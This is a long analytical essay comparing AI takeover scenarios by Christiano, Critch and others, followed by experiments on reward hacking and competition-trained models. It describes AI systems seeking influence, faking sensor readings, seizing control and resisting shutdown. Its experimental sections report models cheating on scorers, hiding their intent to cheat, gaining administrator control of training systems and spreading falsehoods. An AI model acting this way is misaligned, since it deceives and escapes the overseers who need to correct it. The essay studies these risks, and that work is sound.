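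In the slow failure, institutions use AI to pursue goals that stand in for what people want but gradually diverge from it. Companies that once profited by serving customers end up manipulating them. Investors try to use their wealth to change the world, but their advisers only make them believe they have succeeded. Police forces increase people's sense of security by suppressing complaints and hiding their own failures.

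In the process Christiano called "going out with a whimper", people notice such problems for a while and improve the measures. Then this work also becomes too complex for human reasoning, so people hand it to systems that learn by trial and error and pursue some other easily measured goal. By the time anyone attempts a large reform, millions of these systems are working against it.

Some readers thought Christiano was describing the present. One of them, Tobias Baumann, pointed out that organisations already pursue what is easy to measure. He asked why advanced AI should make this worse, since a general intelligence should also be able to pursue goals that are harder to measure. Christiano agreed that AI need not have this weakness. He was describing what he thought was most likely to go wrong, given that machine learning mostly means trying many things and doing more of what works.

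### Systems that seek influence

The sudden failure in the 2019 account begins with an inner alignment failure, which the 2021 story leaves out. Training tries a huge number of behaviors and keeps the ones that score well. A system that wanted influence for its own purposes would also score well, because performing well is a way to get people to trust it with more.

Christiano did not know how often training would produce a system that seeks influence. Such systems could be common, because influence helps with many goals, while the goal people intend is a narrow target. But training changes systems gradually, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to gain anything by seeking influence.

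At first, influence-seeking systems make themselves useful and look harmless. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company takes the money and runs or a law enforcement system seizes resources to stop people from shutting it down. Eventually society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed at once. The systems then have more to gain from controlling what comes after a collapse than from continuing to cooperate.

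The collapse probably starts with a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster. A few systems fail and disrupt others, and frightened people make things worse. Christiano called this "going out with a bang". He also described a quieter version in which military leaders issue an order and find that their forces ignore it.

In the comments on *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo doubted that the systems would let this happen. He argued that the most influential systems would also have the most to lose, so they would have reason to police one another. He compared them to world leaders, who could ruin everything by all launching coups at once but very probably won't. Wei Dai replied that today's leaders would gain little from a coup, whereas AI systems might expect to seize a great deal of human property. He added that many military commanders seized power during China's warlord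 era without especially strong coordination.

Ngo thought the outcome would depend on details such as whether attack was easier than defence. When he later reread the 2019 account, he became less confident in the scenario because it was vague about what the failing systems would do. The 2021 story is much more specific, at least about how its machines take over.

### The accounts side by side

| | Slow failure (2019) | Sudden failure (2019) | 2021 story |
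|---|---|---|---|
| What systems optimise | Easily measured goals, such as profit or reported crime | Their own influence | Outcomes that people will judge to be good in hindsight |
| How good the measures are | Mostly simple figures, which people improve for a while | Tests that influence-seekers learn to pass | Many sensors that check one another and work until near the end |
| What regulation does | Laws come to hide problems | Automated safeguards may themselves start seeking influence | Rules deliver measurable safety |
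| What happens to a state that slows down | It falls behind economically and militarily | Christiano does not say | It becomes militarily irrelevant if it stops alone |
| Warning shots | A vague sense that something is wrong | Some serious failures, but perhaps no medium-sized ones | Frauds and a lost war game, which people learn from |
| How correction ends | Gradually, perhaps with no recognised turning point | In a chain of failures, or when machines ignore orders | People stop recognising true warnings, and then machines secretly seize the sensors |
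| What becomes of people | They get richer for a while but lose their influence | They lose control, probably amid obvious destruction | They die or become powerless |

The 2021 story combines the two earlier failures. As in the slow failure, the machines pursue what people rewarded and have no hidden goals, but the story ends with a seizure of control, as in the sudden failure. Christiano had already warned in 2019 that repairs could make matters worse, because people who were good at stopping small failures early might never see a medium-sized one.

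The two accounts differ most on regulation. In the 2019 account, lawmakers may start with laws that only seem to address real problems. Eventually the laws undermine people's ability to see problems at all, and increasingly convincing stories about where the world is heading replace real improvements. In the 2021 story, the drone rules do make cities safer. The 2021 story therefore gives readers much less reason to conclude that more honest government would prevent the failure, because the machines that hide the final disaster grow out of rules that worked.

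Christiano's view of states that stop alone hardly changes. In 2019 he wrote that some states might "really put on the brakes" but would rapidly fall behind. He added that looking prosperous is one of the AI systems' goals, so countries that carry on would presumably look successful. Competitive pressure has much the same effect in the 2021 story, though the exception for a rival that stops too is explicit only in that version.

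### Whether the endings are really different

Christiano wrote that in the slow failure there may be no "discrete point where consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails". People might still pass a point of no return without agreeing that they had. The 2021 story has a definite final event, but no report shows it. So people may fail to recognise the turning point in either case, and the main difference is whether there is a sudden seizure of control.

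Even this difference is smaller than it looks. After the 2019 account came out, a Vox article described the slow failure as leaving people irrelevant, not extinct. Carl Shulman, a co-author of the 2013 model of races discussed earlier, complained that Christiano's wording misled readers into thinking robot armies would not seize the world. Christiano agreed that there had been a miscommunication and that his description of the slow failure was misleading in one respect. It covered the last period in which people could have avoided disaster, but he expected a robot takeover soon afterwards, perhaps within about a year.

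The 2019 account may stop earlier in a similar sequence of events. Christiano emphasized the earlier period because he thought people's fate would be decided well before any robot army appeared. He also worried that a story about killer robots would make alignment look too easy, since people might think they only had to train AI not to kill anyone.

The exchange with Shulman also shows a real difference between the two accounts. Christiano wrote that inner alignment failures were the only reason for people to worry about their AI killing everyone. He thought that even if people failed to solve alignment, they would most likely solve enough of it to prevent sensor tampering and killings for a long time. Most plausible ways of tampering with a sensor would leave hints, and a weaker AI could spot these and lower the system's reward.

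In 2019, Shulman objected that Christiano's own "unaligned benchmark" describes a machine that controls what its cameras show. Christiano answered that the benchmark described the problem, not the most likely outcome. In his 2021 story, this problem leaves people dead or disempowered without any inner alignment failure.

These differences are weak evidence that Christiano had changed his mind, and the 2021 story is better read as a more extreme case than as a new forecast. He had already said in 2019 that the protections would eventually break down, and he introduced the 2021 story as worse than he expected reality to be. In December 2021 he said on the AXRP podcast that he still pictured a gradual drift by default.

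### What would make the slow failure permanent

A gradual failure needs some explanation of why people don't reverse it. Clarke found this unclear in the 2019 account and suggested five mechanisms, most of which also appear in the 2021 story:

- **Collective action.** Anyone who gives up AI loses out to competitors who keep it.
- **Regulatory capture.** People who profit from the systems lobby against restrictions on them.
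- **Ambiguity.** The measured results look excellent, so those who object have little evidence to offer.
- **Dependency.** People lose the skills they would need to replace the machines.
- **Opposition.** The AI systems resist attempts to change them, because a change would lower their scores.

Clarke used electricity as an example of dependency. If research showed that using it would eventually make the future worse, he expected people to look for ways to modify the network and flaws in the research, but not to stop using electricity.

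He thought the colonisation of New Zealand was a fairly close historical analogy. Each Māori tribe gained by selling land to the British for guns and tools, and tribes without guns suffered terribly in the wars that followed. Trade also made the Māori better off at first, but as a group they were losing control of the country. In 1848 the British bought more than 30% of it for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. Once established, the settlers turned to manipulation, confiscation and war.

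This shows how a whole people can lose its influence through bargains that benefit each tribe. It fits the slow failure better than the 2021 story, because the Māori survived with less control over their future. They could also see what the settlers were doing and fight them openly, whereas nobody in the 2021 story can identify an opponent until it is too late. Clarke considered such precedents far from decisive.

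Christiano's two texts differ most in how the AI systems respond to correction. In the slow failure of the 2019 account, the systems resist reform because it would lower their scores. In the 2021 story, they accept every correction for years because they are trying to please the people correcting them.

### Which story needs more competitive pressure?

In September 2021, Clarke and Sammy Martin published two posts comparing seven AI takeover scenarios, including the 2021 story and both 2019 failures. The posts differ on how much competitive pressure the 2021 story needs.

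In "Distinguishing AI Takeover Scenarios" (8 September 2021), Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin argued that Christiano's 2021 story probably needs somewhat more competitive pressure than the slow failure in his 2019 account, or somewhat faster AI progress. They expected the warning shots in the 2021 story to be more frequent or more severe. Alarming accidents give people more reason to stop deploying AI, so something stronger must be pushing them to continue.

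In their post of 17 September, Clarke and Martin wrote that the 2021 story assumes less competitive pressure than the 2019 account. People in the 2021 story make a much more coordinated effort to fix mistakes, which Clarke and Martin took as a sign that competition leaves them more room to be careful. They also cited Christiano's remark that society in the story handles AI more competently than he expects.

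Both arguments could be right if they are about different kinds of pressure. Suppose a company would lose 40% of its revenue by giving up AI and 1% by auditing it thoroughly. It would be under great pressure to use AI but very little to skip the audits, so we couldn't tell from its thorough audits whether it could afford to give up AI.

The people in the 2021 story are in much the same position. Their sensors, audits and drone rules are a small burden compared with falling behind. The post of 17 September is right that they are under less pressure to neglect repairs, but they may still be under as much pressure to deploy.

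The post of 8 September addresses the more relevant question, but Christiano's text only weakly supports its answer. The 2021 story does describe more definite accidents than the slow failure, and people keep deploying AI despite them. But they also fix the accidents easily, which makes continuing look safe, so competitive pressure only has to outweigh their alarm until the repair seems to have worked. In both texts, a state that stops alone puts itself at a serious military disadvantage, and Christiano never says in which one the disadvantage is greater.

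Their alternative explanation, faster progress, is more promising. In 2019 Christiano gave no timetable like the three years in the 2021 story. He wrote only that rapid progress would make the problems worse and that he was scared even if people had several years. With less time, people could fail to change course even if competitive pressure were no greater.

In the same post of 17 September, Clarke and Martin made two historical comparisons that help explain how people could be so careful and still carry on. Countries have been very cautious about using nuclear weapons, because the damage would be immediate and everyone knows how bad it would be. They have kept burning fossil fuels for decades after learning about climate change, because the benefits come first and much of the harm falls on other people. The early frauds in the 2021 story are more like the nuclear case, since the machines'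 owners soon suffer losses themselves, while the final takeover is more like climate change, because it comes after years of profit and harms everyone.

### Whether the 2021 story has worse sensors

Clarke and Martin pictured each AI system as looking at the world through a window of human feedback and measurements, and trying to make the view look good. They claimed the slow failure has a large, rich and well-defined window, while the window in the 2021 story is smaller and easier to fool.

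The texts suggest that people in the 2021 story have far more information than people in the 2019 account's slow failure. The measures in the slow failure include profits, complaints, reported crime and people's stated satisfaction with life, while the 2021 story has cameras and audits that check one another. Police in the slow failure could lower reported crime by discouraging victims from coming forward. In the 2021 story, they would also have to deal with the cameras that recorded the crimes.

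The claim is easier to defend if it is about how well the sensors resist attack. Clarke and Martin reasoned partly from how the stories end. In the 2021 story the machines fool the sensors and kill people, while in the slow failure people go on living in a world that looks pretty good. Christiano's replies to Shulman also suggest that the sensors in a typical failure would resist attack for a long time. A few well-protected cameras could be more useful than a vast network that machines had built with hidden weaknesses.

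An attack can also succeed against good defenses because the attacker is stronger. Christiano made alignment harder in the 2021 story than he expected it to be, which could explain the worse ending even if the sensors weren't weak.

Besides more warning shots, Clarke and Martin expected the supposedly worse sensors in the 2021 story to bring an earlier point of no return and a smaller chance that the machines would leave some people alone. They put this chance at roughly 50% in the slow failure. If the sensors are actually better, the same reasoning implies fewer unnoticed accidents and a later point of no return, because a machine needs more ability to fake what a hundred cameras show than to improve one statistic.

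### How far piecemeal fixes can go

Clarke and Martin's most useful idea is the "hackability" of alignment, the extent to which piecemeal fixes are enough to align AI systems. If alignment is highly hackable, people can make their systems safe by fixing each problem as it appears. If it is barely hackable, the fixes fail quickly, and people may slow down because of the resulting accidents.

The middle of the range is the most dangerous, because there fixes work on weaker systems and people become confident enough to deploy many more. The same fixes then fail on systems powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Clarke and Martin called this a problem that is "hackable until it isn't" and thought current methods were leading towards it.

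In the 2021 story, people fix every early failure but never align the machines. Clarke and Martin rated alignment as less hackable in this story than in the slow failure, reasoning that people put more effort into fixes and still get a worse result.

This is a fair comparison of the final outcomes, but it leaves out how well the fixes work along the way. In the 2021 story, the fixes are extremely successful at stopping visible misbehavior but fail to change what the systems are trying to do. A single rating for hackability can't separate this story from one in which the fixes barely work, although people would be far more likely to notice the danger in that case.

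Clarke and Martin rated the hackability of the sudden failure as low, because seeking influence is a good strategy under almost any test. They expected early accidents in that scenario to involve violent attempts to gain power, which would be more alarming than a false audit. People would therefore need a stronger reason to keep deploying such systems than in the 2021 story.

### How likely experts thought the 2019 failures were

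*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, which Clarke published with Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett in June 2021, reports what researchers thought of the 2019 failures. In August 2020, the three sent the survey to 135 people working on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably drastic and permanent loss, and estimated how likely each of several explanations was.

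On average, they gave the slow failure 18% and the sudden failure 16%, assuming an AI catastrophe happens. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance of such a catastrophe and accepted both averages would put the overall chance of the slow failure at 1.8% and of the sudden one at 1.6%.

The small gap between the averages means little, because the respondents disagreed so much. The median estimate for each named scenario was between 10% and 12.5%, but every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Respondents were also unsure of their own answers, with a median certainty of 2 on a scale from 0 (complete uncertainty) to 6 (complete certainty).

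The survey did not ask about the 2021 story, which Christiano had not yet posted, and neither average can be used as an estimate for it. In the survey's slow failure, people permanently lose some influence over the future, but in the 2021 story they lose all of it. The survey attributed the sudden failure to systems accidentally trained to seek influence, while the machines in the 2021 story seek good reports. Respondents who had something like the 2021 story in mind might have counted it under "other scenarios", which received the highest average, 25%.

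## Is competition or misalignment the cause?

Christiano and Critch posted their stories a week apart in the spring of 2021. In both, people lose control of an automated economy that keeps them well supplied almost to the end. Christiano says this happens because every machine in his story is misaligned. Critch says competitive pressure causes it, regardless of which company or machine takes each step. People could prevent the disaster by learning to build aligned machines if Christiano is right, but that may not be enough if Critch is.

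In Christiano's story, the machines all succeed in making things look good, but people don't get what they want because no machine was trying to give it to them. He said explicitly that the story is not about helpful machines whose interactions prevent them from helping. In his account, competition helps explain why people deploy such machines and keep them running, but not why the machines deceive people.

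### The production web

Critch's main example, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, is the "production web". AI software that makes business decisions spreads through almost every industry, because companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies trade with one another, replace their remaining workers and eventually need nothing from anyone else. They sell people so many cheap goods that it is hard to prove in court that they do harm. By the time people are certain that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies then gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

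Critch tells this story three times with different details, but people die out in every version. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, governments demand regular reports from the companies, but some countries loosen their rules to attract business, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance.

Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If someone distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it doesn't matter who is in front. It may even be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member. He thinks aligning or shutting down a single AI system or company might likewise achieve little, because the others would carry on.

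The three versions illustrate this idea but don't test it, since Critch chose how each one ends. The process keeps going because any company that slows down loses business. The argument therefore depends on how much a company would lose by looking after people.

### Could an aligned company keep up?

Critch had written that each company in the web is, loosely speaking, maximising production. In the comments, Christiano asked why a company would do that if it was aligned with its shareholders. An aligned company could also automate everything, trade as fast as its rivals and reinvest almost all its income. Competition would force it to produce a great deal, but would not decide who eventually benefited. Christiano asked when such a company would start using its resources against its owners' interests, and why its automated chief executive wouldn't explain to the board where things were heading.

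Critch answered that the board would already have given up such meetings. At first the directors hold regular check-ins with the automated chief executive and correct its course. Then they notice that the check-ins slow the company down, and they tell it to act without them, even if it warns that its decisions will match their wishes less well. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, perhaps partly because of antitrust law. Each board approves a series of steps towards an outcome that none of them wants.

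Christiano replied that this chief executive is clearly misaligned. If researchers made no progress on alignment and companies deployed existing methods anyway, he would expect AI systems to keep a board happy with each decision while drifting further from what the board really wants. A machine that behaves well only when someone can check, and understands that its other actions will lead to its owners' deaths, is a central example of what alignment research is meant to prevent.

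This is a strong reply to Critch's account of the production web. A board that cancels its meetings loses a way to catch bad behaviour, but an aligned chief executive would not want to behave badly once the meetings stopped. Critch's boards do lose something, because even a well-meaning system can misjudge what they want, but it is harder to see why such misjudgements would lead to the owners' deaths.

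Part of the disagreement is about the word "aligned". Critch used it as a matter of degree and thought it unsafe to treat almost perfect alignment as perfect. If each of a million decisions preserved 99.99% of what people cared about, almost nothing would be left, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. This assumes that the losses multiply and that nobody corrects them. A system that was trying to help would presumably look for its own mistakes, though Critch doubted that slightly misaligned systems would reliably correct themselves.

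Another reader suggested that the two men might have in mind check-ins that take different amounts of work. If one team can do the check-in in a couple of days, the AI needs only a little correction, and it seems fair to call it slightly misaligned. If the check-in takes a large share of the effort that went into training the AI, Christiano's description fits better. In the 2021 story, people eventually can't check the AI systems, however much effort they put in.

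### What it costs to look after people

Christiano thought looking after people would cost too little for competition to rule it out. In his example, one person saves 95% of their income and spends the rest, while everyone else saves 99%. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, that person's share of it would have fallen by about half. In a simple model where wealth grows at a rate proportional to the savings rate, the share falls by only roughly a third, because that person's wealth grows about 6,900-fold while everyone else's grows 10,000-fold.

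Critch agreed that supporting humans would require very few resources in the long run, but he thought that ignoring human values could bring a large advantage early on. He imagined two rival cultures that both want to preserve those values. In one of them, influence shifts, too gradually to alarm anyone, toward a group that cares mainly about efficiency. The group's methods make that culture more productive, and the other culture copies them to keep up. Critch added that the productive parts of the two cultures might cooperate better than the cultures as a whole, because it is easier to agree on a simple aim than on everything people value.

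Christiano couldn't see why companies that weren't trying to serve their shareholders would outcompete companies that were. He argued that an American manufacturer that gave its know-how to a Chinese rival would do worse than one that sold it. Critch replied that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained from it. But companies trying to serve their shareholders could make the same bargain, so this doesn't explain why the others would win.

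Carl Shulman, who had also questioned Christiano's 2019 account, doubted that governments would allow the production web to develop. By his figures, the United States, its main allies and China had about two-fifths of the world economy. He noted that these governments already regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. He argued that if honest AI advisers told leaders that everyone was about to die, including them, a handful of governments could force a slowdown. He thought the United States and China might still wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, but that they probably wouldn't.

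Critch was less confident. He estimated at least a 10% chance that this century two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out. He gave at most about a 3% chance to a takeover by a single power.

Honest advisers would not help much if they were bad at predicting danger. One reader described military AI systems that mean well but bargain badly. They commit to retaliating at the slightest provocation and assure their leaders, in good faith, that this is safe. A war then starts too quickly for anyone to stop it. Shulman thought systems powerful enough to be given such authority should be able to forecast the risk. The reader replied that leaders might trust a system to handle a conflict because it had done well at other tasks.

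This is a more convincing case of disaster without misalignment than the production web, because nobody in it has to want a bad result. But it also requires machines that are poor at one crucial task and leaders who don't find out in time. It would not explain the deliberate deception in Christiano's story.

### Removing one cause at a time

One way to test the two explanations is to imagine *Another (outer) alignment failure story* with the same machines but no competition. If a single government ran the whole world economy, American officials would no longer have to match China's boom, and investors would no longer worry that someone else would get rich first. When the factories became incomprehensible, the government could leave them idle while experts studied them, without giving a rival any military advantage.

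Even without rival states, the government might keep expanding the automated economy, since the benefits of the boom would be just as visible and its dangers just as hard to point to. Cities would also still need defences against criminals with drones. If the expansion continued, the machines would still be looking for ways to produce perfect reports, and the story could end as before. But people could stop without falling behind a rival, and they would have much more time to decide.

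If competition stays but every machine is aligned with its operator, the financial adviser avoids the Ponzi scheme, the watchdogs give honest warnings, and no machine weakens the sensors or tries to seize them.

Much of the earlier plot would stay the same if the AI systems were aligned. Investors would still rush into the boom, and both countries would still build armies that move too fast for people to follow. A thief's drone may be perfectly aligned with the thief, and an aligned army can fight a catastrophic war if its government orders one. But both governments would have honest forecasts of that danger and inspectors they could trust, so a joint halt would be much easier to arrange.

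Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarised both stories for the *Alignment Newsletter*, thought each was plausible because it combined a failure of coordination with a failure of intent alignment. He thought the stories would no longer seem very plausible if people eliminated either failure or made it much less serious. Critch agreed.

For the 2021 story, the test mostly supports Shah, but removing misalignment and removing competition don't have equal effects. Nobody carries out the final seizure if the AI systems are aligned, whereas removing competition leaves them able to do it and only takes away people's best reason for letting them get that far. Christiano is therefore right that misalignment does the damage, but competition, Critch's explanation, better accounts for why frightened people don't stop in time.

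Critch's argument leaves open the possibility that people could live safely with slightly misaligned machines if they reduced competitive pressure and kept up constant oversight. Another reader, comparing the two stories, took Christiano's as a counterexample, because people in it try something like this and it works for a while before failing catastrophically. The counterexample is only partial, because the people in his story never reduce the competition between states.

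### Which problem researchers should work on

Critch also had a practical aim in this dispute. He wanted more new researchers to study how companies and countries with AI could bargain and govern themselves. He expected technology companies to keep working on alignment anyway, because they want their systems to do what they are told. Christiano pointed out that in the production web, trillion-dollar companies try to align their systems and fail so badly that their shareholders lose everything, which could not happen if the incentive to solve alignment were strong enough.

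Critch answered that companies would make their systems only reliable enough to give the owners an advantage, which might not be enough for people to survive in a world full of such systems. This is a sensible account of what a company would pay for, but it supports Christiano as much as Critch, because if companies stop short of the alignment people need, someone else has to do the remaining alignment work.

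Shah guessed that extra technical research would do more good on intent alignment than on coordination, but he thought that for any one person this difference mattered little compared with which subject interested them more. Critch agreed with that too, and complained that people kept interpreting his case for coordination as an argument against alignment research.

### Christiano's earlier view of competition

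In 2018, three years before the story, Christiano told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that the competitive pressure to develop AI "in some sense, is the only reason there's ...". If everyone's property were completely secure, he explained, cautious people could keep their resources and take things slowly. In reality, they might lose a violent conflict, and even in peace, those who develop technology faster get more of the resources that nobody owns yet. For example, he expected a country that was ten years ahead to expand into space first and claim more of what is there.

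Christiano then qualified the remark by saying that most people want nicer things next year, so many would deploy AI as soon as it was practical even if they had no rivals. He thought there would still be a problem, "maybe a third as large or something like that". This is a rough guess about AI risk in general, but it fits the version of the 2021 story without competition, in which comfort alone might keep the boom going.

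In the same interview, Christiano said that nobody knew how to build AI that was both as effective as possible and robustly beneficial. Developers therefore have to trade one against the other, and competition pushes them towards effectiveness. He wasn't saying that aligned machines would be just as dangerous. People could agree to use the beneficial kind even if it was less effective, or researchers could find a way to make it equally effective. The technical solution would leave competition in place but remove the reason to choose a dangerous machine.

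### People losing out to aligned systems

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if that research succeeded. In its account, economies and states serve people largely because they need them. American workers receive about 60% of the country's GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so most companies need people both to produce things and to buy them. Governments need people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. If AI replaced people in all these roles, companies and governments would have much less reason to look after them. Some states that live on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens.

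Competition makes this drift hard to resist, as it does in the 2021 story. Kulveit and colleagues think the drift can occur without any conspiracy among machines, even while each AI system "successfully follows the local specification of its goals". People might stay rich for a long time while their share of the economy shrank, but eventually be unable to afford land or energy.

The obvious remedies can create new problems. A government could tax AI companies and give everyone an income, but people would then depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes. The paper also quotes Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result. In 2021 he gave a figure of at least 10%, though for a slightly different event.

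In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that all humans could lose power even if alignment is solved, but he guesses that this is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power among a few people or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He also questions whether handing decisions to aligned AI would be bad, since people are often selfish and incompetent. In reply to Kulveit, he argues that people could keep their share of a growing economy by having AI systems invest for them, much as venture capitalists do now.

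Another critic thought people would ask their aligned advisers whether a new arrangement would cost them their power, and reject it if so. A defender of the argument answered with a model of two groups. Group A asks its AI to make the group as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Group B asks for the same thing, on condition that its humans stay in charge. The defender predicted that if only the more powerful group survives, it will be group A, and its humans will no longer be in charge.

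The critic replied that group B's AI could seek power in the same way and let its humans decide later how to use that power. Keeping people alive would be cheap, since feeding everyone costs only about 1% of world GDP. The critic saw the main disagreement as whether alignment is a one-time burden on a group or a continuing one.

Repeated delays for safety set a country back much more than a single delay. Suppose an economy doubles every year. If a country delays by one month to make its systems safe and then grows as fast as its rival, it stays at about 94% of the rival's size. If it needs an extra month for every doubling, it falls to 59% after ten years and keeps falling. In that case, people may know how to build aligned systems and still not use them, because competitors who skip the extra month pull further ahead. The defender thought this situation was more realistic than a complete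 solution to alignment.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a further objection to gradual accounts in general, which is that they assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. This is plausible while people are getting richer, but less so once they no longer have enough, since they might use their remaining power to disrupt the economy that AI development depends on.

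Kulveit replied to Davidson that AI systems in large institutions would probably be aligned with the institution rather than with the people nominally in charge of it. His example was Britain's tax authority, which collects money in the King's name although the King now has almost no say in how it is raised or spent. A reader objected that English kings did not lose their power peacefully. Parliament fought and beheaded one king, and later overthrew another. The example therefore shows that people can keep a title after losing its power, but it is weak evidence that they would lose that power without a fight.

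Kulveit's point about institutions is harder to dismiss. When a ministry or company operates an aligned system, it may be unclear whose wishes count. An AI system could reliably do what a government department wanted while citizens gradually lost influence over the department's goals.

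## Experiments on feedback, competition and auditing

Whether misalignment or competition does more of the damage, the 2021 story depends on claims about AI systems that researchers can partly test today. The story requires that training on measured success teaches machines to satisfy the measure instead of its purpose, and that corrections fail to undo this. It also requires that competition makes conduct worse and that auditors miss what has gone wrong. Most of the experiments use language models that write text and code, so their conditions differ greatly from the story's factories and drones.

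### Models that cheat on their tests

A simulated robot claw that was supposed to grab a ball learned to hover in front of it instead, which looked like success to the person judging it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists this among the early cases of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The claw repeated the movements that people approved of, without any awareness that they were misleading.

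Recent language models understand much more of what they are doing, as METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) shows. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, gave OpenAI's model o3 programming and research tasks. When asked to write a fast program, o3 found the answer that the scoring system had already calculated, submitted it, and kept the scorer from timing the program properly, so that it seemed to run almost infinitely fast. The evaluators asked o3 ten times whether this plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered no every time.

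An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on a large collection of software tasks, but in every run on one research task. METR suggests that o3 may have cheated more on the research tasks because it could see the whole scoring program there.

In another experiment, the evaluators varied the instructions for a single task. They ran each version 20 times and counted how often o3's first response included a plan to cheat.

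| Added to the instructions | Runs with a plan to cheat, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 19 |
| Do not cheat | 16 |
| Do not reward hack | 14 |
| The result will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 14 |

With so few runs, chance could easily explain the differences from the original 16, but plain instructions clearly did not stop the cheating. People who did METR's tasks for comparison earned more for higher scores, yet the evaluators know of only one who cheated in a similar way. But people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

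A model can cheat without caring about its score in the way the story requires. OpenAI and Apollo Research tested more directly whether a model cares about its score, in work that Rogero summarises. They trained o3 to hold certain beliefs about what users, developers and the grading program each preferred, then checked whose preferences it followed when these conflicted. o3 strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as training went on. This supports Christiano's assumption that training can make a system aim at approval, but it fits at least as well with one of his alternative versions, in which a system comes to care about its own training score.

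Newer models still cheat. Rogero reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one set of coding tasks. Cursor, which makes programming software, had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a different coding test. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Some of this retrieval would be harmless outside a test, since most employers are happy for a programmer to find a published fix.

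Researchers disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor found that they generally did, except among OpenAI's GPT models. A test called ImpossibleBench gave the same result except among Claude models, while another, SpecBench, found less cheating by more capable models.

### Whether corrections remove the behaviour

In a November 2025 study, Anthropic researchers taught a model about ways to cheat and then trained it on real programming tasks where those methods worked. According to Rogero, this drastically increased other unwanted behaviour, including deception and sabotage of safety research. Training on human feedback then made the model behave well in casual conversation, but not in more complex tasks.

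A tester who only chatted with the model would have thought the problem was solved. Repairs of this kind mislead people in the 2021 story. The researchers made the result more likely by giving the model knowledge of how to cheat, though o3 and its successors evidently learned to cheat without that help.

The study also found a remedy that worked better, called inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable. A model that cheats is then following instructions, and it picks up much less of the other bad behaviour. Nobody fully understands why this works, other researchers have found gaps in it, and its inventors recommend it only alongside other defences. It is still evidence against the story, because it changes what a model learns from cheating even when nobody catches it.

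Penalties have worked less well. METR warns that they can teach a model to hide its cheating, as happens with the factory's AI in the story. When OpenAI researchers penalised a model for showing an intention to cheat in its written reasoning, the model could learn to leave the intention out and cheat anyway.

METR would prefer that developers fix the scoring program each time a monitor finds a new trick. The trick then no longer raises the model's score, so the model has less reason to hide it. The engineers in Christiano's story use both approaches. Fixing the scoring program is the better one, but someone has to find each trick first, and a model may have others. When the developers of the Qwen models blocked some ways of reaching GitHub, a code-sharing site, the models tried other commands.

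The most alarming case of 2026 was an accident rather than an experiment. Rogero recounts that for more than two months, OpenAI models in training exploited an internal software system, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control of it. OpenAI found out when the system crashed in early July. The company removed the models' access, fixed the weaknesses they had used and continued training. Days later, the models found a new way to communicate through the same system. Soon afterwards, they attacked outside targets, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to cheat on their tests.

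People in the 2021 story also find a problem, fix it and carry on, and then something worse happens. But the story depends on machines that leave no evidence, and the OpenAI models left plenty.

### Models trained to win customers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when language models compete for an audience. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news articles. Another model played 20 people, who each read two competing versions and chose one. The researchers then trained the writing model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a variant, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each version.

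They tested the trained models on 1,024 new products, politicians or articles. They used GPT-4o, a larger model, to detect false or harmful statements, and human evaluators checked its accuracy. The table gives results for the variant with predicted thoughts. A gain of 5 points means that the trained model beat its untrained version in 55% of contests.

| Task | Model | Gain in contests won (points) | False content before training | False content after training |
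|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The researchers also counted populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, and some kind of harmful content increased in nine out of ten comparisons. The models had instructions to stay truthful, but one sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, which the product description did not mention, and a social media post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons.

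The effects are smaller than they look from the headline figures. Llama's rate of misrepresentation in sales pitches rose by 14%, or about three more pitches in 1,024. El and Zou summarise the election results as a 4.9% gain in votes alongside 22.3% more disinformation, but their tables give those figures for different models. With the simpler training method, Qwen misrepresented products 57% more often but won hardly any more contests. Llama's social media posts became more accurate as they became more popular.

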